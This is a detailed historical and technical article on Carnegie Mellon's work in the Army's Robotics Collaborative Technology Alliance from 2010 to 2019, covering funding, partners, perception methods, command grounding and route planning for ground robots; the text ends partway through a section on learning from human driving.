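# Carnegie Mellon in the Army Research Laboratory's Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance, 2010–2019

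## The alliance and Carnegie Mellon's place in it

The Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance (RCTA) was a ten-year research programme on military ground robots. The US Army Research Laboratory (ARL) funded and led it, and did the research with a consortium of companies and universities. The aim was a robot that could work alongside soldiers with much less remote control. Carnegie Mellon University, in Pittsburgh, belonged to the consortium from the first agreement in 2010 to the closing event in October 2019. It took part through its Robotics Institute, which includes the National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC), and worked mainly on perception, planning, and getting a robot to follow instructions in ordinary language.

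The Army already used unmanned ground vehicles (land robots with no person on board), for instance against roadside bombs. Soldiers ran them almost entirely by teleoperation, meaning a person controls the robot continuously from a distance. That ties up a soldier, and it fails when the radio link fails. Jon Bornstein, who managed the alliance for ARL, wanted something closer to a working dog, a comparison he made in the Army Research Laboratory's *Army leverages private industry, academia to advance robotics research* (2010). The alliance's *Robotics CTA FY 2011 Annual Program Plan* (2011) called for abilities well beyond teleoperation and close supervision, but not human-level ones.

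An earlier Army alliance of the same name began in 2001 and ran for nine years, according to AFCEA's *Army Taps Industry and Academia to Advance Robotics*. Bornstein and Borgia's *Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance* (2007) listed Carnegie Mellon among the earlier alliance's members. Carnegie Mellon's *CTA Robotics* appears to describe that programme too, since its three technology areas match those of the old alliance, not the new one.

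### Dates and money

ARL issued the programme announcement on 2 February 2009 and made the award in 2010, under cooperative agreement W911NF-10-2-0016, which is why Army pages give both years as the start. According to *Army Robotics Researchers Look Far into the Future*, ARL extended the alliance in 2014 to April 2020. The members held their closing event at NREC in October 2019.

The Army Research Laboratory planned to spend $63.2 million over the first five years and possibly another $66.5 million over the next five, for a total of $129.7 million. General Dynamics, the lead company, gave a figure of $220 million in an announcement carried by Army Guide. The larger total includes a parallel contract, worth up to $90 million, for moving the technology into other government programmes.

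All of these figures are ceilings from the start of the programme. The Army's final spending and Carnegie Mellon's share of it do not appear to be public. The University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory, the GRASP Lab (2010), announced that it expected $9.8 million over five years, about 15% of the planned total. This indicates what a major university partner could receive, but Carnegie Mellon's share can't be estimated from it.

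The U.S. Army budget paper *University and Industry Research Centers* (2017) lists $4.6 million for the alliance in fiscal 2016, $4.0 million in 2017, and a request for $4.1 million in 2018. These figures cover only basic research, but the alliance also did applied research. The extension was first planned at roughly $13 million a year, so if the Army kept to that plan, most of the money came from elsewhere in the budget.

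### Management and members

The 2009 announcement called for companies and universities "acting as equal partners in a research enterprise", though they had different jobs. ARL supplied the alliance manager, first Bornstein and later Stuart Young, who held the post by 2018, when the Army Research Laboratory published *Army's robotics alliance rallies researchers to develop robots for future combat*. General Dynamics Robotic Systems, the integration lead, had to combine the members' research into working systems and then lead their transition to Army development and acquisition programmes.

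In the early years, the consortium wrote an annual programme plan that set out individual tasks and subtasks. A Research Management Board commented on the draft, and Bornstein and General Dynamics' manager, Robert Mitchell, approved the final version. The board saw the 2011 draft on 21 January, and the consortium submitted the revision in March. All members shared costs by contributing robots, simulation software, research in kind, workshops and short courses.

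The research fell into four technical areas. The alliance's 2011 plan contains 37 tasks:

- Perception (8 tasks) dealt with sensors and with understanding terrain, objects and human activity.
- Intelligence (10 tasks) dealt with the robot's knowledge of the world, its tactical behaviour and its learning.
- Human-robot interaction (10 tasks) dealt with communication, trust and teamwork.
- Dexterous manipulation and unique mobility (9 tasks) dealt with arms, legs and unusual ways of getting about.

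In its final years the alliance reorganised this work around three capabilities. The U.S. Army described them in 2019 as manoeuvre at operational tempo in unstructured environments, complex missions that people and robots carry out together, and mobile manipulation.

Carnegie Mellon's partners brought quite different things:

- General Dynamics Robotic Systems, whose place General Dynamics Land Systems takes in later lists, brought system integration and a route to Army vehicles.
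- Boston Dynamics was the maker of BigDog, a four-legged robot to which the 2011 planners hoped to fit an arm.
- The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA, worked on 3-D mapping, terrain classification and grasp planning, among other things, according to JPL's *Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance (RCTA)*.
- The University of Pennsylvania developed Canid, a four-legged robot with a flexible spine, together with ARL.
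- The University of Central Florida contributed research on how soldiers and robots work as a team.
- QinetiQ North America was the maker of the Talon, a small tracked robot; the alliance's baseline test in August 2011 used a Talon-based machine.
- Florida State University worked on motion planning that takes account of the energy a route will cost.

The membership changed over the decade. Lists from 2010 and 2011 include Florida A&M University, which Florida State had replaced by late 2014. Boston Dynamics, which Google had recently bought, did not continue into the extension. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology was a member by July 2016, when ARL published *US Army Research Laboratory (ARL) Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance 2014 Capstone Experiment* (Childers, Lennon and colleagues, 2016). The final list, in ARL's *Army advances robotics research* (2019), again has eight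 members and gives Carnegie Mellon's unit as the Robotics Institute.

### Carnegie Mellon's people

Martial Hebert, a computer-vision researcher, had been in the alliance since the beginning, according to the U.S. Army. He recalled that robots could recognise some objects at the outset, but only with more computing power than this kind of vehicle could carry. The Army's article gives his post in 2019 as director of NREC, which looks like a slip, and twice gets the centre's name wrong. Carnegie Mellon University had described him in 2016 as director of the whole Robotics Institute, and *Computer Vision Expert Martial Hebert Named Director of Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute* (Keay, 2014) had relayed the announcement of that appointment. Hebert has since become dean of the university's School of Computer Science (Heater, 2026, *Martial Hebert on Why Self-Driving Cars Took So Long*).

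The report by Childers and colleagues lists 26 authors, four of them Carnegie Mellon researchers: Jean Oh at NREC, and Aaron Johnson, Arne Suppe and Luis Navarro-Serment, listed only under the university. The title page establishes that they contributed to the account of the 2014 experiments, but not who did what.

Carnegie Mellon's work also spanned technical areas. Key research staff from Carnegie Mellon and Central Florida sat on both the intelligence team and the human-robot interaction team. The planners arranged this because one team was studying what members of a mixed squad need to know about each other, and the other had to find a form in which a robot's software could store that knowledge and update it during a mission.

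### What the Army wanted the robots to do

The alliance took its intended missions partly from Lieutenant General Rick Lynch, a former commander of the Army's III Corps, who had proposed four needs for robots in the field. The 2011 plan turns each into a sequence of steps:

| Mission | The robot's part |
|---|---|
| Bomb disposal and route clearance | Go to a suspected bomb, inspect it, and handle it with permission |
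| Surveillance ("persistent stare") | Find a good and concealed vantage point, watch, report what matters and answer questions |
| Convoy and supply | Load supplies, drive in traffic, replan when the route is blocked, unload |
| Robotic wingman | Move with a unit, watch for threats, exchange targeting information, "engage with permission" |

The wingman was to carry a weapon, and the mission table's only condition on its use is the phrase about permission. None of the 37 research task titles mentions weapons, although one concerns locating teammates and targets. The alliance was paying for the abilities common to all four missions, such as taking an order and getting to the right place.

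The alliance worked out its most detailed schedule for bomb disposal, together with the Navy's bomb-disposal technology division and after talking to soldiers who did the job. Within about three years, a robot was to drive itself to grid coordinates over rugged ground. Within five, it was to find its way to a place described in words, such as "the rubble pile behind the blue track". Within seven, it was to learn simple handling tasks from soldiers and rejoin a moving unit by itself.

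### The five barriers

Robots of 2011 could do very little of this, and the planners blamed five barriers.

They put the world model first. This is the robot's stored description of its surroundings, its mission and itself. It can hold metric information about where surfaces are and semantic information about what things are, such as a door or a car. The metric information often comes from LADAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light and returns a cloud of 3-D points. Existing systems had either a metric model that was no use for reasoning about a mission or a model made of concepts with no connection to physical positions. The alliance wanted one model that linked concepts and positions in both directions, so that "door" would be attached to a particular patch of wall.

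The second barrier was that robots' perception served only driving. A typical robot sorted the ground into green, yellow and red according to how easily it could cross, and it struggled to tell a person standing still from a barrel or a mailbox. It could not usefully act on the planners' example order, "Go block the back door of this building". To follow that order, a robot has to pick out the building, know that buildings have backs, expect a door that it may not be able to see yet, and choose a place to stand that stops people getting out. A map of passable ground helps with only part of the last step.

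The third problem was planning. Engineers scripted the robots' limited behaviour, and planning software worked well only when there were few choices and the facts were fairly certain, so operators had to keep stepping in. Fourth, robots and soldiers had no shared understanding of missions and roles. Soldiers distrusted a robot that might stop or change course for no apparent reason and could not explain why. Finally, robots hardly learned. Correcting a mistake meant bringing an engineer to the field or sending the robot back to its developer.

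The barriers depend on each other, and the back-door order involves at least three of them, because the robot has to perceive the building, represent it in its world model, and plan using some account of what blocking a door involves. Carnegie Mellon's later work on scene labelling and command following addressed this part of the problem. Bornstein was still using a back door as his example in *Army Robotics Researchers Look Far into the Future*, where he imagined posting a robot to watch who came out. He conceded that the alliance was not as far along as it would have liked, and said its research was meant for "the system after the next system".

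### Where the effort went

The 2011 plan put 61% of the alliance's resources into the foundations of autonomy, 18% into teaming and 21% into enhancements such as better sensors, new mechanisms and software for smaller machines. The 61% for foundations included 21% for semantic perception, 14% for adaptive behaviour, 9% for self-knowledge and shared understanding, 8% for the world model and 7% for "deep learning". (These five figures add up to 59%, probably because of rounding.) The planners used "deep learning" mainly to mean learning at the level of concepts, as opposed to copying a movement, and not the large neural networks that the term now brings to mind.

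A National Research Council panel reviewed ARL's robotics research in July 2011. In the *2011-2012 Assessment of the Army Research Laboratory* (2013), the panel rated the combined research of this alliance and a sister alliance on very small robots as cutting edge. The panel also thought ARL's robotics portfolio leaned too heavily towards analysis, and asked for more experiments and more near-term results. It did not rate the two alliances separately, or Carnegie Mellon separately from its partners.

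The alliance planned experiments in two stages. Researchers would first test their own components, for example by measuring how often a program detected the right objects in a set of recordings. Components that did well could then go into an integrated research assessment, which would test several of the alliance's technologies together. The plan's first example was a robot that watches people, notices a soldier with a weapon, and uses its knowledge of the mission to decide whether the soldier is a comrade or a threat worth reporting. Testers would score the final report and each step leading to it, since if a report was missing, the robot might have failed to see the soldier, to judge that he mattered, or to put the message together.

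ARL designed these assessments and ran them with the consortium's members, as Childers and colleagues explain, so the people who built the software helped to test it but did not design the tests.

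## How the robots recognised objects, buildings and people

The robot that ARL tested in October 2014 took orders that referred to objects such as a building or the traffic barrel behind it, so its software had to turn camera images and laser readings into named objects at known positions. *Semantic perception for ground robotics* (Hebert, Bagnell and colleagues, 2012) had set a wider goal for the alliance: robots should also understand how objects relate to each other, and what the people in view are doing and intend to do. The 2014 robot could name objects and track people. Carnegie Mellon's work on predicting where people will go next used recorded video rather than this robot.

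### From sensors to named objects

The vehicle was a Clearpath Husky, a four-wheeled robot about a metre long. Childers and colleagues write that the main LADAR, a General Dynamics model, sat 0.7 m above the ground and had a blind zone of about 4 m around the robot. A second laser scanner, 0.25 m above the ground, detected obstacles inside that zone. A stereo camera and one other camera supplied the images.

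The onboard computing ran on four Mac Minis, each with a quad-core processor and 8 GB of memory. Several institutions had written the software for different systems, so General Dynamics built a program called RFRAME to pass messages between the parts. RFRAME, low-level planning and vehicle control took up one computer, leaving three for everything else, including perception.

A classifier gave every pixel in the camera image one of ten labels: building, traffic barrel, car, fire hydrant, grass, tree, sky, asphalt, concrete or unknown. The software then matched the labelled pixels with the LADAR's 3-D points and used the labelled points to name and locate each object. The software added each object to the world model and updated it as the robot's viewpoint changed.

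The label list suited the test site, an Army training village with paved streets and nine full-scale buildings, but it had no label for the village's gas pumps. The robot used Active Deformable Part Models, a detector by Menglong Zhu and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, to find them. A deformable part model treats an object as a set of parts that can shift slightly relative to each other, so one model can fit an object seen from somewhat different angles. The detector proposed boxes in the image, then ran a second check to discard false ones. The robot combined this detector with the pixel labels to find barrels, cars and hydrants.

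| Target | Method on the 2014 robot | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Ground surfaces, buildings, cars, barrels, hydrants | Pixel labels | Munoz, Carnegie Mellon |
| Gas pumps, and a second method for cars, barrels and hydrants | Part-based detector | Zhu and colleagues, Pennsylvania |
| Doors | Search of building facades | Childers and colleagues name no developer |
| People | Body-part detector, then grouping of LADAR points | Published method by Yang and Ramanan, from outside the alliance |

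### How the pixel labels worked

*Inference Machines* (Munoz, 2013), a Carnegie Mellon doctoral thesis, describes the labelling method. It is most likely the work that Childers and colleagues cite for the robot's classifier.

A patch of grey pixels could be road, wall or overcast sky, and a program can usually tell which only from the surroundings. The standard way to use those surroundings was to write one function, often called an energy, that scores any labelling of the whole image, and then search for the labelling with the best score. An image with a hundred regions and ten possible labels for each has 10<sup>100</sup> labellings, so the search generally has to be approximate. Training a model around an approximate search can fail badly, and in some known cases it never reaches a stable answer.

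Munoz, Bagnell and Hebert, in *Stacked Hierarchical Labeling* (2010), did without the global function. They divided the image into large regions, divided those into smaller ones, and so on down to small patches. Then they trained a series of fairly ordinary classifiers, one level after another, to predict what share of each region belongs to each label. Using shares means that a region containing both a wall and a tree doesn't have to be one or the other. Each classifier works from the region's own appearance and from the predictions already made around it:

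$$b_{i,t} = q_t\big(f(x_i),\; g_t(x_i, B_t)\big)$$

Here $b_{i,t}$ is the predicted set of label shares for region $i$ at step $t$, and $f(x_i)$ describes the region's colour, texture and shape. $B_t$ holds all the earlier predictions. The function $g_t$ summarises the relevant ones, which come from the larger region that contains region $i$, from its neighbours, and from the image as a whole. The predictor $q_t$ computes a score $\phi_k$ for each label $k$ and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

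$$q_t[k] = \frac{e^{\phi_k}}{\sum_l e^{\phi_l}}$$

Training adjusts the scores until the predicted shares match the true shares in hand-labelled images as closely as possible.

In this example with invented numbers, three patches of ground lie side by side, and each can be labelled either asphalt or grass. From appearance alone, the left patch scores 2 in favour of asphalt, the right patch 1.5, and the middle patch, which is in shadow, −0.2. In round 1 there are no earlier predictions, so the program just converts these scores into probabilities. In later rounds it first adds a context term to each patch's appearance score, equal to 4 × (the neighbours' average probability of asphalt − 0.5).

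| Probability of asphalt | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Round 2 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Round 3 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The middle patch starts as probable grass and switches to asphalt in round 2 because both its neighbours are probably asphalt. If it had been bright green, with a score of −3, it would have reached only 0.17 in round 2 and stayed grass. The real method learns how much weight to give context and trains separate predictors for successive steps instead of reusing one rule.

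The later predictors also have to learn to correct the earlier ones. A predictor does better on the images it trained on than on new ones, so a second predictor that learned from those results would rely on the first too much. Munoz and colleagues avoided this by holding back a tenth of the training images at a time, training a temporary predictor on the rest, and passing on only its predictions for the held-back images. In one of their test images, a person stood inside a large region that was labelled "building". One level down, the region fitted the person but still had the wrong label, and at the next level it was correctly labelled "foreground".

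On the Stanford Background Dataset, a set of outdoor photographs with eight labels, the method labelled 76.9% of pixels correctly, compared with 76.4% for a rival that used a global energy and 72.8% for the same kind of classifier without context. For foreground objects, the category closest to the cars and barrels a robot needs to recognise, the figure was only 63.5%. The shares also indicated how reliable the labels were. Where the leading label's share was at least 0.2 above the next, 82% of the labels were right, compared with 40% elsewhere.

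The clearer advantage over the global method was speed. Labelling took about 12 seconds per image, still far too long for a moving robot, compared with 30 seconds to 10 minutes for the global method. The 12 seconds did not include the time to divide up the image and measure its features.

Ross, Munoz and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Message-Passing Inference Machines for Structured Prediction*, applied the idea to points that repeatedly pass predictions to their neighbours. One version uses a single predictor throughout. To train it, they ran the current predictor on the training scenes, recorded the inputs it received, paired them with the correct answers, and retrained on these and all the earlier data. Ten to twenty repetitions were often enough. On 17 3-D laser scans with about 1.6 million points and five labels, this version labelled 98.0% of the points correctly, compared with 97.5%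 for one conventional model and 98.5% for another, the best in the comparison.

Neither of these two papers acknowledges the alliance. The Office of Naval Research and a QinetiQ North America fellowship supported both, and a Canadian research council also supported the second. QinetiQ was an alliance member, but that doesn't mean the alliance funded the fellowship. The basic method is therefore Carnegie Mellon work that the alliance took up. The paper that extends the method to two sensors is the first to acknowledge the RCTA agreement.

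### Combining the camera and the laser

Cameras and lasers don't record the same points. A laser gets no reading from the sky or from anything beyond its range, and it samples a scene much more sparsely than a camera. A tree may hide a wall from one sensor but not the other. Earlier systems usually treated one sensor's data as primary, added the other's measurements where the two matched, and discarded the rest.

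Munoz, Bagnell and Hebert (2012), in *Co-inference for Multi-modal Scene Analysis*, kept both. They ran one chain of predictors on regions of the image and another on regions of the 3-D point cloud. At each step, a region also receives the latest predictions for the regions that it overlaps in the other sensor's data:

$$h(x_k) = \sum_l \frac{\nu(x_k, x_l)}{|x_k|}\,[\,b_l,\; 1\,]$$

In this formula, $\nu$ is the area of overlap between regions $k$ and $l$, $|x_k|$ is the area of region $k$, and $b_l$ is the prediction for region $l$. The extra 1 at the end records how much of the region has a counterpart. Without it, a value of 0.2 for "car" could mean either a weak prediction over the whole region or a strong prediction over a small part of it.

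They tested this on 372 street scenes collected from a vehicle, with 29 categories, and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both false and missed detections. For large vehicles in the point cloud, F1 rose from 0.27 with the older approach to 0.57. The flat side of a bus resembles a wall in laser data, and predictions from the image helped to tell them apart. But for traffic signals in the images, F1 fell from 0.28 to 0.18. None of the laser models could detect anything so small, so their predictions could not help label the images. Labelling both kinds of data took 0.46 seconds per scene, compared with 0.84 seconds for two separate models, again excluding the time to prepare regions and features.

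The 2014 robot may not have used co-inference. Childers and colleagues describe a simpler sequence, in which the classifier labels the image and the software then adds the LADAR data. ARL had tested object labelling in October 2012, when it assessed whether an unmanned ground vehicle could detect and classify objects. In their summary, Childers and colleagues call the labelling successful but give no score, so the benchmark figures above are a better guide to its accuracy, though they come from other scenes and label sets.

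All of this work was done just before neural networks became the standard method in computer vision. Engineers chose the colour, texture and shape measurements by hand, whereas current networks learn their own. Off-road robots now commonly feed camera images and laser points into one network, which produces an overhead map showing the terrain's height and how hard it is to cross. Developers often train this network on records of the robot's own driving as well as on hand-labelled images.

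### Finding doors and people

The door detector saved time by searching only the facades of buildings, which it found using the pixel labels. It could therefore find doors on a building only if the classifier had labelled the building correctly.

The detector ran continuously, so a door might already be in the world model when the robot reached its position. If not, the robot waited a fixed time for new detections and then reported how many doors were in view. The alliance intended a soldier to choose among them on a screen. In the preliminary experiments of 2014, the robot instead turned to the door nearest to the direction it was facing.

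The robot found people with Yang and Ramanan's detector, which looks for the parts of a body and draws a box around them. The ten pixel labels did not include "person", and labelling was also a poor way to find people, with F1 scores of 0.47 in images and 0.26 in point clouds for the street scenes that Munoz and colleagues used. Other software grouped the LADAR points inside the detector's box to work out where the person was. If the world model already contained a person of similar shape close by, the software updated that track. Otherwise, it added a new person.

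In one example from 2014, two people came out of a building, stood still for about five seconds and then walked along the wall. The pause gave the detector time to draw its boxes and match them with LADAR points. Someone trying to slip out unnoticed would probably not pause. The lighting also caused difficulties.

The alliance had tested people detection in November 2011, in its first integrated research assessment, when a stationary vehicle had to detect and track moving pedestrians. Childers and colleagues give the test's purpose in their summary but no score. The robot also stood still during the 2014 door-watching task, and detecting people is easier from a standstill than while driving.

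### Forecasting where people will walk

In *Activity Forecasting* (2012), Kitani, Ziebart and two colleagues, all at Carnegie Mellon, tried to predict a pedestrian's route from the surroundings. They used Munoz's labelling code to identify pavement, grass, cars and six other things in the scene. The paper acknowledges funding from the RCTA agreement and other sources.

Their program divides the ground into cells. Each cell $s$ has a list of features $f(s)$, such as how likely it is to be grass and how far it is from a car, and a list of weights $\theta$ expresses how much walkers like or avoid each feature. A route's probability depends on the total over all the cells it crosses:

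$$p(\text{route}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_t \theta \cdot f(s_t)\Big)$$

The program learns the weights from recorded walks. It first works backwards from the destination to estimate how attractive the routes there are from each cell. It then works forwards from the start to find how often a walker with the current weights would visit each cell. If these simulated walkers cross more grass than the real ones did, for example, the program makes grass less attractive and repeats the process. This technique is called inverse optimal control because it works back from behaviour to the preferences behind it. In the test scenes, the program learned that people tend to keep to the sidewalk even when cutting across a car park would be shorter.

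The experiment used 92 surveillance videos from two places, in which people walked to a car, left a car or passed through. The researchers trained the program on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. They gave it the start and the destination and measured log-loss, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to the real route. The program scored 1.594, compared with 1.935 for a model that looked only one step ahead and 2.197 for a random walk. This means the program assigned a probability of about 20% to the step a person took, compared with 14% and 11% for the other two. Its predictions were still spread over a wide range of routes.

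In practice a robot rarely knows where someone is going. In a separate test, the program also had to infer the destination, and for most activities its error was near its minimum after about 30% of the walk. The weights also worked in new places. A model trained only at the first location did slightly better at the second than one trained at the second, probably because the first location supplied more examples.

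The method could also repair gaps in tracking. With one tracker that often lost people, it cut the average error from 52.1 to 1.4 pixels, measured on the ground plane. But the model accounted only for fixed surroundings, not other pedestrians, and the researchers assumed they knew the camera's position and settings. The 2014 robot's door-watching software reported where people were but did not forecast where they would go.

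### Recognising objects by rendering them

A robot that has to pick things up needs to know exactly where an object is and which way it faces, often when another object partly hides it. *PERCH* (Narayanan and Likhachev, 2015), short for "perception via search", presents a method for working this out, developed at Carnegie Mellon with RCTA funding. The method generates possible arrangements of the objects, renders the depth image that each would produce, and keeps the arrangement that best matches the sensor's data. Many other recognition programs rely on an object's distinctive features and work less well when those features are covered.

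The cost of an arrangement is a count of points that don't match:

$$J = \#\{p \in I : d(p,R) > \delta\} + \#\{p \in R : d(p,I) > \delta\}$$

$I$ is the set of 3-D points from the sensor, $R$ is the set from the rendered scene, and $d$ is the distance from a point to the nearest point in the other set. The tolerance $\delta$ was 3 mm in the main experiment. The first count rises when the arrangement does not account for something the sensor measured, and the second rises when the arrangement includes a surface the sensor did not detect. Hidden parts of an object add to neither count, because the renderer leaves out whatever the sensor could not have detected.

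Trying every arrangement would take far too long, since three objects with 100 possible positions and 10 possible orientations each give a billion scenes. Narayanan and Likhachev instead add objects one at a time, ordered so that no new object hides an earlier one. Each object then adds its own amount to the cost, so the program can search a tree of partial scenes, concentrating on the promising ones. The search guarantees a cost no higher than a chosen multiple of the lowest available (three times in the main experiment), but a scene with a low cost can still have objects in the wrong places.

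Narayanan and Likhachev tested PERCH on 22 tabletop scenes of household objects that touched or hid one another. It placed 69 of 80 objects within 10 cm of their true positions, which was their standard for a correct identification, and more than 20 within 1 cm and 5 degrees. It beat both methods they compared it with at every level of precision. The average search rendered more than 15,000 scenes and took 6.5 minutes on two cloud machines with 40 virtual processor cores each. They said it needed much more work before a robot could use it in real time.

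PERCH also needs someone to supply a 3-D model of every object in advance, tell the program which objects are present and how many, and remove the table and background from the data. In this version, objects could slide and turn on the table but not tip over.

These requirements matter for the alliance's manipulation robot, RoMan, a tracked machine with arms and hands that cleared debris in a 2019 exercise. RoboticsTomorrow's *Military Drills for Robots* lists Carnegie Mellon among the partners and describes the aim as a robot that reasons about unknown objects, but does not name the recognition method. PERCH, at least as published in 2015, could have helped only with objects the team already had a model of.

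## How an instruction became a route

In one command, a soldier told the 2014 robot to stay left of a building and "navigate to a traffic barrel that is behind the building." The navigation software had no map of the village, and from its starting point the robot could detect only the front of the building. It had to identify the building the soldier meant, estimate where a barrel behind it might be, and get there while staying to the left of the building.

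General Dynamics built the robot's world model, called the Common World Model, and the RFRAME message software. Carnegie Mellon researchers did most of the work on matching words to objects and choosing a route. *Toward Mobile Robots Reasoning Like Humans* (Oh, Suppé and colleagues, 2015) describes how these parts worked together. Ten of the paper's eleven authors were at Carnegie Mellon and the other, Robert Dean, was at General Dynamics. The paper acknowledges the RCTA agreement and a grant from the Office of Naval Research.

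### The structured command

The navigation software didn't work on English sentences. It used the Tactical Behavior Specification, a command language with a fixed grammar and a very small vocabulary. The example divides up as follows:

| Part of the command | In the example | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Action | navigate | What to do |
| Action constraint | left of the building | Which way to go |
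| Goal | a traffic barrel | Where to finish |
| Goal constraint | behind the building | Which barrel |
| Mode (optional) | none | Manner, such as "quickly" or "covertly" |

The grammar has four actions (navigate, search, observe and grasp), three modes, eight spatial relations and twelve names for objects and surfaces. A command can join constraints with "and" or "or", negate them, or nest them, as in "a traffic barrel behind the building near the car". Soldiers could therefore give the robot fairly complex orders, but only about things like cars, barrels and buildings.

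### The Common World Model

*Common world model for unmanned systems* (Dean, 2013) set out the first phase of the model. Dean wrote the paper on the second phase with Jean Oh and Jerry Vinokurov of Carnegie Mellon. Besides metric and semantic information, the model held information about the robot itself, such as its position, its current task and the state of its components. Childers and colleagues stress that a change in one kind of information could update the others, which made the model more than a database. For example, new laser points on a wall could change the building the wall belonged to.

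Programs at three levels read the model and wrote their results back to it. The mission level put actions in order, such as navigating to a building and then searching for a door. The attention level handled geometry, including routes. At the interaction level, controllers moved the robot, typically running at least ten times a second.

### From a front wall to a route

The software first looked for flat surfaces in the LADAR points, recorded them as walls and joined neighbouring ones. New walls in the world model triggered a mission-level program that tried to complete the building.

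This program used ACT-R, a system for simulating how people perform psychological tasks. The experimenters had stored outlines of buildings in its memory. The program picked the most informative group of walls, based on the number of walls and corners and the distance from the robot, and looked for a matching outline. It then moved the outline to fit the measured points as closely as possible and used the result as its prediction, which it replaced only if a later one fitted better.

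The next step was symbol grounding, or matching a word in the command to a particular object in the world model. "Building" now had a candidate, but "traffic barrel" had no good one. In the case that Childers and colleagues illustrate, the robot had detected a real barrel, but it was in the wrong place, in front of the building, so the grounding program reported low confidence.

Oh and colleagues treated the command as information about the world rather than relaxing it. If a soldier sends a robot to a barrel behind a building, there is probably a barrel there. The software started with the building, the landmark on which the rest of the phrase depended, and then looked for barrels behind it. When it found none, it added a predicted barrel at the place that best fitted "behind".

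With both objects in the model, confidence rose enough for the robot to plan. It made a cost map that favoured ground to the left of the building. The PMAP planner, for which NREC had issued a user's guide in 2007, could combine this map with maps of other factors, such as difficult terrain. The Field D* search method then found the lowest-cost route.

As the robot drove, its sensors confirmed the predicted building. Near the rear corner it detected a real barrel, made that its goal and planned again. On another run with the same command, several buildings stood close together and there was no barrel at the predicted spot, but the robot found the real one nearby. If it had not, the software could have predicted another barrel somewhere still out of view. The method could therefore recover from a wrong guess about the barrel's position, but not from a soldier's mistake about whether the barrel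 existed.

Predictions mattered because the robot was short-sighted. It once detected a building 46 m away, but it could identify fire hydrants accurately only within about 10 m. The team discarded detections of anything other than buildings beyond 25 m, since a false one could send the robot off in the wrong direction. On average, the world model contained 8.3 detected objects and 3.2 predicted ones. (Oh and colleagues put the predicted share at 40%, but that is closer to the ratio of predicted to detected objects.)

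Between December 2013 and August 2014, the team tried 30 different commands in 46 runs at a military training site in Pennsylvania, and 35 runs succeeded. In the other 11, the robot started on a valid plan but stopped early, for example because the network failed or an operator thought the route looked unsafe. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the average run was only 21 m.

Childers and colleagues chose their picture of the example command partly because it was easy to interpret. In ARL's complete missions that October, the buildings the robot perceived and predicted were generally less accurate than those in the picture.

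### Learning "behind" and "left of"

People disagree about what spatial words mean. Some judge the left of a building from where they are standing, others from its main entrance. In *Grounding Spatial Relations for Outdoor Robot Navigation* (2015), Boularias, Duvallet and colleagues therefore had the robot learn these words from examples. All four authors were at Carnegie Mellon, and the alliance funded the work.

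For each pair of landmark and candidate object, the program measured the distance between the two objects and the angle between the line from the robot to the landmark and the line from the landmark to the candidate. The angle is zero if the candidate is straight behind the landmark, 180 degrees if it is in front, and about 90 if it is to one side. The program used the angle's sine and cosine, which together distinguish left from right. For buildings, it replaced the robot's line of sight with whichever of the building's two main axes was closest to that line, and measured distance from the nearest corner.

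The probability that object $j$ is the one in relation $R$ to landmark $i$ is

$$P_{R,i}(j)=\frac{\exp\big(w_R\cdot\phi(i,j)\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(w_R\cdot\phi(i,k)\big)}$$

where $\phi$ is the list of measurements, $w_R$ is the list of weights for that relation, and the sum runs over all the objects. The researchers used twenty examples to learn six relations: left, right, front, behind, near and away. Each example contained a simulated scene, the robot's position, a command and the object that a human teacher considered the best answer. Training adjusted the weights to make the teacher's choices as probable as possible.

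The program then combined position with the uncertain results of object recognition. Suppose a soldier asks for the car behind the tree. In this invented example, one object has a 0.9 probability of being a car and a 0.2 probability of being the thing "behind the tree", while another has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7. Multiplying gives 0.18 and 0.35, so the robot would choose the second object, even though it is less likely to be a car.

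The 2014 system's label probabilities also accounted for the classifier's known mistakes. The classifier often labelled some of a barrel's pixels "car" but rarely labelled a car's pixels "traffic barrel", so an object with an even mix of the two labels was more likely to be a barrel.

Boularias and colleagues tested the method on a robot in five scenes, with ten commands in each. The robot picked the intended goal for 43 of the 50 commands, and for 41 of those 43 its planned path also followed the requested manner of driving. The researchers scored the plan, not whether the robot reached the goal. The robot picked the right goal for 22 of the 25 longer commands and 21 of the 25 simple ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the extra detail making the goal less ambiguous, which is plausible, but a difference of one command is very weak evidence for it.

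In a simulated test, three people often interpreted the same command differently. The robot's choice of goal matched the most common answer for 80% of commands, but all three people agreed on only 40% of the simple commands and 20% of the complex ones. They also disagreed about what driving "covertly" meant. A robot trained by one soldier might therefore not do what another expects.

The action constraint needed a different kind of learning, because "left of the building" had to shape a whole route. People demonstrated suitable paths, and the program learned weights $w$ that turned features of a path, such as its shape and its position relative to the building, into a cost. It reduced this quantity:

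$$\ell(w)=w\cdot\phi(\hat\xi)-\min_{\xi}\,w\cdot\phi(\xi)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term is the cost of the demonstrated path $\hat\xi$, and the second is the lowest cost of any available path. They are equal only when no available path has a lower cost than the demonstrated one. The last term keeps the weights from growing too large.

### Learning from a person's driving

ARL and Carnegie Mellon later taught a Husky driving habits in the field. *Robot Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2018), by Wigness and Rogers of ARL and Navarro-Serment of Carnegie Mellon, introduced the method. Brady (2018) reports in *Army researchers teaching robots to be more reliable teammates for Soldiers* that the alliance funded the research and that the robot learned to keep to the edge of a road and to use buildings as cover. A longer account by the same three researchers, *Robot navigation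 from human demonstration* (2022), adds more trials and a way to correct the robot while it is working.

The software divided the ground into cells and made a separate map for each feature, such as road, grass and obstacles. Blurred copies of these maps recorded how close each cell was to a feature, so the robot could learn to drive on the road but near the grass. At first, Munoz's classifier labeled the terrain, processing about one image every two seconds. A neural network later did this about four times as fast.

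The maths is the same as in the pedestrian forecasts by Kitani and colleagues. The weights $\theta$ give each cell a reward, and a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. Each round of training changes the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\Big(\phi_{\text{demo}}-\sum_s D_s\,\phi(s)\Big)$$

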